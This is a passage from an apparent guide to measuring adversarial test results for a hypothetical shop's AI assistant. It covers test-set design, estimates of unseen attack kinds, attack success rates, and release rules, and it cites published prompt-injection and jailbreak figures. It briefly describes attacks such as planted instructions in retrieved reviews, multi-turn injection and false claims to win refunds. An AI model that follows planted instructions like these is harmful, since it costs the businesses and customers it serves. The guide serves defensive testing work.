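| Version of the search | Failures found | Categories with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| All requirements | 47 | 6 of 6 |
| No variety requirement | 39 | 4 of 6 |
| No coverage requirement | 44 | 2 of 6 |
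| No limit of 1,000 prompts | 52 | 6 of 6 |

Without the coverage requirement, the program found only three fewer failures but missed four whole categories. A team that only counted failures would hardly have noticed the missing categories. Without the limit on prompts, the program found five more failures, but the paper's efficiency score, apparently the number of failures per 100 prompts, fell from 4.7 to 1.1.

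The counts are small, and the main results come from one model rather than a product with its own rules. The coverage measure also counts a category only if an attack succeeds, so an application that resisted every attack would have zero coverage, however thorough the testing. The shop's grid counts serious attempts instead, and the team can separately mark the cells where an attack succeeded.

The coverage requirement involved no trade-off in this study, but it sometimes does. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) gave one tool 529 attempts per scenario under two strategies. One strategy succeeded in 67.0% of scenarios using 20 of 34 techniques, and the other succeeded in 42.9% using 31. A team may therefore want to run a broad search to fill the grid and a narrower one to see how badly the worst cells fail.

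The variety of attacks can also shrink during a search. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) notes that repeated learning from narrow output can gradually eliminate rarer kinds of attack, and recommends tracking the mix of attacks alongside their success rate. The shop could recount the grid after every few hundred machine-written attacks.

### Estimating what nobody has found yet

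Even a full grid contains only the kinds of attack that somebody wrote down. The Good–Turing method gives a rough idea of how much is missing. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), Good published it in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where the British broke German codes during the Second World War.

Suppose recruited testers have made 4,000 attacks on a test copy of the assistant, and 400 succeeded. The team sorts the successes into kinds. It has found some kinds dozens of times and 24 kinds exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is

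chance that the next success is of a new kind ≈ kinds found exactly once ÷ successful attacks found = 24 ÷ 400 = 6%

Of the 400 successes, 24 are the only one of their kind. If the successes arrived in random order, the last one had a 24 in 400 chance of being one of these, and so of being a new kind when it arrived. This method works because the next success should have about the same chance of being new.

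The 6% applies only to successful attacks. Since one attack in ten succeeds here, the chance that the next attack will both succeed and be of a new kind is about 0.6%.

The estimate is also quite uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee from earlier statistical work. With N successes, and an accepted probability γ (gamma) of being wrong, the error is at most

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N)

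For 400 successes and a 5% chance of being wrong, this comes to about 0.26, so the team can be 95% confident only that the true figure is below about 32%. The real error is probably smaller, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible mix of attacks. Still, the team would need more than 10,000 successes to guarantee the estimate to within five percentage points. It should treat the 6% as an estimate, not an upper limit.

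The estimate depends on how the team defines a kind of attack. If it treats claims to be a supervisor, a shop manager and someone from head office as three kinds instead of one, more kinds will appear only once. If 100 kinds appeared only once, the estimate would be 25% for the same attacks. The team should settle its definition before counting and keep it the same from one release to the next.

The estimate also assumes that the next attack is drawn independently from the same source as the earlier ones, and that the system hasn't changed. If one tester wrote 60 of the 400 successful attacks and then leaves, the next attack comes from a different mix of people. A new filter or model makes the old count out of date because different attacks will succeed. The estimate also doesn't measure harm. The unseen 6% could include new ways to get a harmless poem or a customer's address.

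Li and colleagues address another problem, repeated checking. A team will want to check the estimate as it goes and stop when the number looks low enough. Each check is another chance to stop on a lucky run, so a guarantee that holds for one planned check no longer holds. Li and colleagues' method works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below a limit, gains money when a session reveals no new kind of failure, and loses money when it reveals one. When the gambler has won enough, the team has strong evidence that the chance is below the limit, and the guarantee holds no matter how often the team has checked.

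They tried this on records of about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. On average it took 3,045 sessions to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. Using a model to label most sessions reduced the number that needed a fully reliable label to 896, but raised the total to 8,943. These were mostly ordinary sessions, and the 10% is a share of all sessions, so the numbers aren't comparable with the shop's 6%.

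Li and colleagues' method can also correct for test sessions that differ from real use, if the developer knows how much each type of task is over- or under-represented. The shop could find this out for delivery questions but not for next month's attackers, so it can't use such a correction to turn the testers' 6% into a forecast for the live assistant.

### Turning a discovery into a permanent test

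A team gets little lasting benefit from finding an attack if nobody runs it again. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) argues that red teaming is often an occasional exercise whose findings rarely reach a permanent test set. Lee and Kahng interviewed five people who build AI products, including banking chatbots, and found that test sets were often informal collections. One interviewee had spent two months adjusting prompts until the team "just had to settle".

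One tool asks the user to explain each failure in a sentence, then generates a small group of similar cases for the user to label. In an experiment, 16 people built larger test sets and wrote more specific instructions with it than with a simpler tool. The study didn't involve real attackers, but the procedure suits attacks well. If a customer gets a late refund by giving a false delivery date, the team might write "the assistant believed the customer instead of the order record". The team could then add a refund request for a wardrobe with a false delivery date, a request where the false date comes late in the conversation, and an honest customer whose order record shows a recent delivery.

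These become regression tests, which a team runs after every change to check that what used to work still does. Even a change that looks harmless can break something. When Commey tested how well Qwen 2.5, a small open model, answered questions from documents, adding some general rules to the user's prompt reduced the number of passes from 26 out of 30 to 9. The tests covered citations and content and didn't include attacks, but an instruction about tone could presumably weaken a refund rule in the same way. Zhou points out that a model developer's update can also alter a product's behaviour when nobody has touched the product's own code, so the shop may not know that anything has changed.

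Commey suggests keeping a set of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run on every change. The shop could run its 150 most serious attacks each time and all 300 before a release. Each case's record names its source, so the team can see which sources have stopped producing anything new.

### Fresh attacks for each release

The people who improve the assistant read the attacks that succeeded and change its instructions to stop them. After a few rounds, the assistant may have become good at resisting those 300 attacks but not much better at resisting others. Lee and Kahng's workflow has this risk because it uses the same cases to revise the instructions and then to evaluate them.

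The team should therefore collect new attacks for each release, perhaps 60, and keep them from everyone who works on the assistant's instructions or filters. The attacks can come from any of the sources already described. The team runs them once before the release and then adds them to the regression tests.

Suppose 3% of the old attacks and 15% of the fresh ones succeed against the assistant (invented figures). Either the team has fitted the assistant to the old attacks, or the fresh ones are harder. Running the fresh attacks on the previous release as well can help the team tell which. If 15% also succeed there, the latest changes have stopped the known attacks without making the assistant better at resisting new ones.

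### Retiring cases and guarding the set

Some attacks will fail against every version for a year. Running them takes time and makes the assistant look safer than it is. The team can retire them, but should archive them and run them again before switching to another model, because the new model may have a weakness that earlier ones didn't. OWASP similarly recommends setting aside attacks whose risk the owner accepts, in case the product or the owner's tolerance for risk changes.

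Retiring attacks that always fail raises the attack success rate even if the product hasn't changed. The team should record the date of the change and recalculate older results without the retired cases. It should also check that each cell still has its minimum number of cases, since an attack that always fails may be the only one of its kind.

Test cases can also leak into the data that developers use to train models, and a good result is then no more informative than one on a public collection. Commey recommends using private test sets and material written after the model's training ended, and checking whether the model can recite a case word for word. Another check is to reword some of the cases. If the assistant resists 50 old attacks but gives way to 10 of them when they are reworded, it may have learned the wording rather than the rule. The shop sends its attacks to a rented model whenever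 it runs the tests, so it should find out whether the model developer may train on what customers send.

Different people need to see different parts of the set:

| Part | When the team runs it | Who may read it before the release |
|---|---|---|
| Regression tests | The most serious after every change, all of them before a release | Everyone who works on the assistant |
| Fresh portion | Once, before a release | Only the people who write and grade it |
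| Archive | Before a change of model, and once or twice a year | Everyone who works on the assistant |

Even the regression tests shouldn't be published online or given to every contractor. Anyone who sees an attack that succeeded last week can repeat it until somebody fixes the fault. The shop's customer-service staff could use one to get a 200-euro refund, including after they leave.

### What a fixed set still does well

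A fixed set is the best way to compare two versions of an application, because both face the same attacks. It costs little to run, and others can repeat it. Wei and colleagues developed a search method to find what fixed sets miss, but they recommend using such searches alongside fixed sets, not instead of them.

The regression set is also good at catching old faults that return. Suppose the shop fixed a fault last spring that let customers claim two refunds on one order. In October it switches to a cheaper model, and a programmer rewrites the refund tool. Testers are unlikely to try the double refund again because they remember that it stopped working. The regression set still contains it, so running the set will show the same afternoon whether the fault has come back.

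## What failure rates on adversarial tests mean

The furniture shop's team runs its 300 attacks, and 60 succeed, a failure rate of 20%. (All the shop's figures are still invented.) That rate describes only the attacks in the test set, not the share of customers who get an undeserved refund. In the live product, the user is adversarial in 1 of every 2,000 sessions, or 50 of the month's 100,000. If real attackers succeeded as often as the test attacks, they would succeed in 10 of those 50 sessions, which is 0.01% of all sessions that month.

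### Why the two scores don't average

Suppose the assistant also fails 20 of 1,000 ordinary test cases, or 2%. Combining the two sets gives 80 failures in 1,300 cases, or 6.2%. If the team then writes 700 more attacks that succeed as often as the first 300, the combined rate rises to 11%, even though the product hasn't changed.

Weighting the two scores by traffic fixes this but almost completely hides the attacks. The weighted failure rate is 2.009%. If the next version fails on 40% of attacks instead of 20%, the rate rises to 2.019%, a change nobody would notice.

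Model developers have the same reason to keep the scores separate. In July 2026 Anthropic published results for a test of coding agents with 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 5 refused 89.0% of the malicious requests and helped with 99.8% of the legitimate ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% and helped with 91.6%. Opus 5 has the better average, but a company worried mainly about misuse might prefer Sonnet 5.

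### What an attack success rate has to state

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked test cases, in which the attacker gets the forbidden result. These two rates can differ greatly. Suppose a team runs ten test cases ten times each. The attack works nine times in one test case, six times in another, once each in five others, and never in the remaining three. The success rate is 20% by attempt, since 20 of 100 attempts worked, and 70% by test case, since seven of the ten test cases had at least one success.

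A rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the team also states:

- the goals, and how many test cases each has;
- the attacks, including who wrote them, against which version, and whether the attacker could react to replies;
- the number of attempts at each test case;
- the grader, and how often it is wrong;
- whether the rate averages all attempts or counts a test case as soon as one attempt succeeds.

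The team also has to decide whether to count attacks that never reach the model. In one of its browser tests, Anthropic counted only the attacks that each model encountered. If the furniture shop's search retrieves the supplier's planted review in 40 of 100 runs, and the assistant follows it in 8 of them, the attack succeeds in 8% of all runs and 20% of the runs where the assistant read the review. The 8% rate is more useful for estimating losses, and the 20% rate is more useful for judging how well the assistant itself resists the attack.

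The length of the attack can change how large the gap between two models looks. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests of 15 models by Cisco, which sells security products. Single-message attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and attacks spread over a conversation succeeded 24.7% of the time. For Amazon's Nova Micro, the figures were 64.9% and 30.9%. Nova Micro looks about 24 times as vulnerable as GPT-5.4 on single messages, but only about 1.25 times as vulnerable over a conversation.

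### From a few attempts to several

An attacker who fails can try again, so the team may want to know how likely at least one success is in k attempts. If it has run a test case n times and the attack succeeded c times, the estimate is

chance of at least one success in k attempts ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no success, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one. For four runs with one success, the groups are few enough to count:

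| Attempts (k) | Possible groups of runs | Groups with no success | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 25% |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The estimate is 100% because the four runs form only one group of four, and that group contains the success. Four new attempts could still all fail. If the attack works 25% of the time, four new independent attempts would include a success about 68% of the time. The formula is still correct on average, because 32% of teams in this position would see no success and estimate 0%. But a team with one test case gets a very rough estimate, so it should average the estimates over many test cases and run each case more than k times.

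The team should also apply the formula to each test case separately before averaging. Suppose two test cases have four runs each, and the attack always works in one and never in the other. An attacker with two attempts at each case breaks one of the two, or 50%. If the team pools the runs into four successes out of eight, the formula gives 79%.

### A hundred attempts at 1%

The formula can't cover more attempts than the team has run. To go further, people often assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and that the attempts are independent:

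chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each adversarial attempt has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A product that resists 99% of attempts could therefore fail against most people who spend an evening trying to break it.

Measured success rates often rise more slowly with repeated attempts than they would if each attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

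An average failure rate doesn't show how many test cases will fail under repeated attempts, partly because some cases are much easier to break than others. If an average of 1% comes from one test case in 100 that always fails, 100 attempts at each will still break only that one. Failures were similarly concentrated in Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5. The attackers made ten attempts in each of 129 environments, and 3.7% of the attempts succeeded when the model had no extra safeguards and could reason before acting. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the attackers would have broken about 40 environments. They broke 11, and more than four in ten of their attempts in those 11 succeeded.

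Attempts can also be near-copies of one another, and a tester may learn little more from a hundred rewordings of a trick that the assistant already resists than from one attempt. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which one automated attack tool found 7,132 successful attacks on a small model and another found 4,282. Researchers then trained a copy of the model on each collection and tried new attacks on 40 difficult tasks. In the worst case, the copy trained on the larger collection failed 19 tasks and the other failed 11. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks, which would explain why more attacks didn't give more protection. The test was small, but they saw the same pattern in three of four set-ups.

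Assuming that attempts are independent can also underestimate the danger, because an attacker who learns from each reply may have a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. The furniture shop would do better to let some testers make as many attempts as a determined fraudster would than to extrapolate from one attempt per tester.

### No successful attacks in 300 tests

If 300 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be above zero. With a success rate of p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. This equals 5% when p is about 1%, so the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives the same answer as a shortcut.

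This bound applies only to the pool of attacks from which the team randomly drew its 300. If that pool was 1,500 messages written by a language model, the bound doesn't cover a fraudster with a different idea or a trick that somebody publishes next month. The tests also have to be independent. If the 300 attacks are 30 rewordings each of ten ideas, the team may have run closer to ten tests, which would put the bound at about 26%.

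The team filled its grid by severity, so the shop's own set of 300 isn't a random sample. Clean results on it are good news about those attacks, but the 1% bound doesn't apply.

Anthropic reports that, with its strongest safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser environments. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent gives an upper bound of about 0.2% on the attack success rate. Counting environments instead gives about 2.3%, which is more sensible because attempts in the same environment tend to succeed or fail together. But Anthropic picked the environments itself, so even 2.3% isn't a bound on the rate customers will face on the web.

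### When two success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. The paper offers the analogy that nobody would judge a new drug by comparing its two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate, even in a very large trial.

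They say that comparing two rates is meaningful if both rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each estimate is accurate. To check the first condition, a team has to say what counts as success, which mix of goals it has in mind, and what the attacker knows and can do.

A 2023 paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an established one, both against Meta's Llama 2. The new method collected 392 answers to each harmful request, and a program picked the most promising one for grading. The established method collected only one. If each answer had only a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 independent answers would include at least one harmful one 98% of the time. The gap may therefore reflect the number of tries more than the quality of the method.

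Chouldechova and colleagues reran the newer method to see how much changing the settings contributed. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% under almost all of the 49 settings. The rate for the best of 49 answers differed much more between settings, and was highest with those that made the model's answers more varied. They then took 160 requests from another study and simply asked each one 50 times. At least one answer was judged harmful for 83% of the requests, while the best of that study's 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88%. The researchers acknowledge that the studies used different graders, so these figures aren't strictly comparable either. Still, a jailbreak method scored on the best of 50 attempts should at least beat asking the same question 50 times.

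The same 160 requests also illustrate the condition about accuracy, because some asked for things no sensible policy forbids, such as tips on using dating apps. Graders can also distort a comparison, even when they are equally accurate on both systems. In a worked example, two systems each fail half the time and the grader correctly judges 80% of each system's answers, but the measured failure rates are 60% and 46% because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

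The experiments used old models, but the argument is mostly arithmetic and doesn't depend on them. Chouldechova and colleagues say it doesn't apply to red teaming that only looks for examples of failure. If a tester gets another customer's address out of the furniture assistant, the shop has a fault to fix, no matter how many other attempts failed.

The shop's most common comparison, between an old version of the assistant and a new one, can meet both conditions fairly easily if the team runs the same attacks the same number of times on both, uses the same grader, and has a person check some replies from each. The source of the attacks is a harder problem, because attacks collected by beating the old version give the new one an unfair advantage.

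### How developers reported repeated attempts in 2026

Developers often publish a system card, a document describing how they tested a model. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. These are the model's results for planted instructions in coding tasks, where an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The safeguard is a program that checks what the model reads.

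| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Attempts, with safeguard | Scenarios, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 | 2.09% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 | 0.18% | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 | 0.41% | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 | 0.09% | 5 |

Opus 4.8's failure rate is either 7% or 58%, depending on the measure. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. With the safeguard on, successful attempts on Mythos 5 fell from about 36 to 33, but they broke three more scenarios. The change is small enough that it may well be due to chance.

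Even within one card, similar numbers may not be comparable. Opus 5's rate was 0.56% in coding and 0.54% in tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen. But in the coding test the attacker had practised on earlier models, while in the screen test it optimised its attacks directly on the test scenarios. The screen test also had only 14 scenarios, and all the successful attacks came from one of them.

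The card also compares Anthropic's models with other companies' models, using attacks from a Gray Swan competition. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its rivals' models through their public services, which may have them, so this difference probably didn't favour Opus 5. It marked the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro as not directly comparable because that model had been a target in the competition.

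A test can also change while its name stays the same. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 5 refused 83.6% of the malicious coding requests, down from 89.0% in July, and attributed such differences to updates of the test. Its newer model, Mythos 5.1, refused 90.3%, which is 6.7 percentage points better than Opus 5's September result but only 1.3 points better than its July result. The furniture shop should likewise rerun the old version of its assistant whenever it changes the test set or the grader.

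Reporting results by type of task matters as much as reporting the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in one coding setting, but when it operated a computer screen, a single attack worked 17.8% of the time and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. An average of the two settings would be of little use to a company that needs the model for only one of them.

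A single outside tester is probably a better source for comparing models than several developers' own cards. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker from Gray Swan that gives attackers' success rates within 15 attacks for every model. The rates ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. A gap this wide should influence a shop's choice of model, but the rates can't show how many late refunds its assistant will pay.

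### Ten incidents a month, or two, or two hundred

The furniture shop's basic forecast is simple. It expects 50 adversarial sessions a month, and if 20% succeed, it will have 10 incidents. The test set can't confirm either number for next month, so the team should see how much the forecast changes with other assumptions:

| Assumption | Calculation | Incidents a month |
|---|---|---|
| Basic forecast | 50 × 20% | 10 |
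| Real attackers are less skilled than the testers | 50 × 5% | 2.5 |
| The 20% is per attempt, and each attacker makes three independent attempts | 50 × 49% | 24 |
| There are ten times as many attackers | 500 × 20% | 100 |
| Another 400 people copy a trick that works half the time | 10 + 400 × 50% | 210 |

The number of attackers has a larger effect here than their skill. Better testing can't reduce that number, but the shop can watch for sudden increases and limit the total amount the assistant may refund in a day.

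The incidents also differ in how much harm they do. NIST suggests analysing attack results for each task as well as in total. For the shop, the basic forecast might divide like this, with costs in euros:

| Goal | Sessions | Success rate | Incidents | Cost of each | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undue money | 15 | 20% | 3 | 200 | 600 |
| Another customer's data | 1 | 10% | 0.1 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
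| Free computing | 18 | 25% | 4.5 | 0.10 | under 1 |
| Embarrassing screenshot | 12 | 15% | 1.8 | 500 | 900 |
| Prohibited content | 4 | 15% | 0.6 | 1,000 | 600 |

Leaks of customer data make up 1% of incidents but about half of the expected cost. A change that stopped every request for free computing would nearly halve the number of incidents but save the shop less than a euro. These costs are rough. Customer data also needs its own limit, because savings elsewhere shouldn't make up for a leaked address.

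### A release rule

The team can work out how many attacks to test from how many leaks the owner will accept. If one attacker a month is after customer data, there will be 60 such sessions in five years. If the owner will accept no more than one leaked address in that time, the success rate per session must stay below 1 in 60, or 1.7%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 180 randomly drawn attacks with no leak. Even if the 110 attacks in the team's grid were a random sample and none leaked an address, they would only show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 2.7%.

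If ten such attackers came each month, the team would need about 1,800 tests without a failure. Changing the order tool to return only the logged-in customer's own orders, whatever query the assistant sends, would take less work. The shop also can't randomly sample future data thieves, so it should want both the tests and the restriction.

Refunds allow a looser limit. If the owner will accept an average loss of 1,000 euros a month, up to a third of the month's 15 attack sessions can succeed at 200 euros each. Suppose 11 of the 55 test attacks on money succeed. If the 55 are typical of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 31%, which is still within the limit.

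The rule also needs a comparison with the previous version. According to SC Media, Cisco recommends that developers hold back a model for review if the success rate for the most effective kinds of attack rises by more than three percentage points. The furniture shop's set is too small for such a strict rule. If each of 300 attacks had a 20% chance of success on every run, two runs of the same version would show an increase that large about one time in six. After such an increase, the team could rerun the attacks whose results changed and block the release only if the increase persists.

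Cisco also recommends a manual review when a model's failure rates for single messages and conversations differ by more than 15 percentage points, as they did for eight of the 15 models it tested. Such a gap shows that one test can't replace the other. But a model that failed 60% of each test would have no gap, so the shop should set a limit for each rate.

The complete rule might then be:

- no leaked address in at least 180 attacks on customer data;
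- no more than 11 successes in 55 attacks on money, with the 200-euro limit holding every time;
- no lasting increase in successful attacks of any kind since the previous version;
- no more failures than before on ordinary test cases and legitimate look-alikes, each scored separately.

After the release, the shop can check its forecast against the accounts. It expects three undeserved refunds a month, so if it finds 12, there are more attackers than it thought or they succeed more often than it thought. About one month in 20 should have none by chance. Several such months in a row would suggest that real attackers are weaker than the testers, or that nobody is noticing the refunds.
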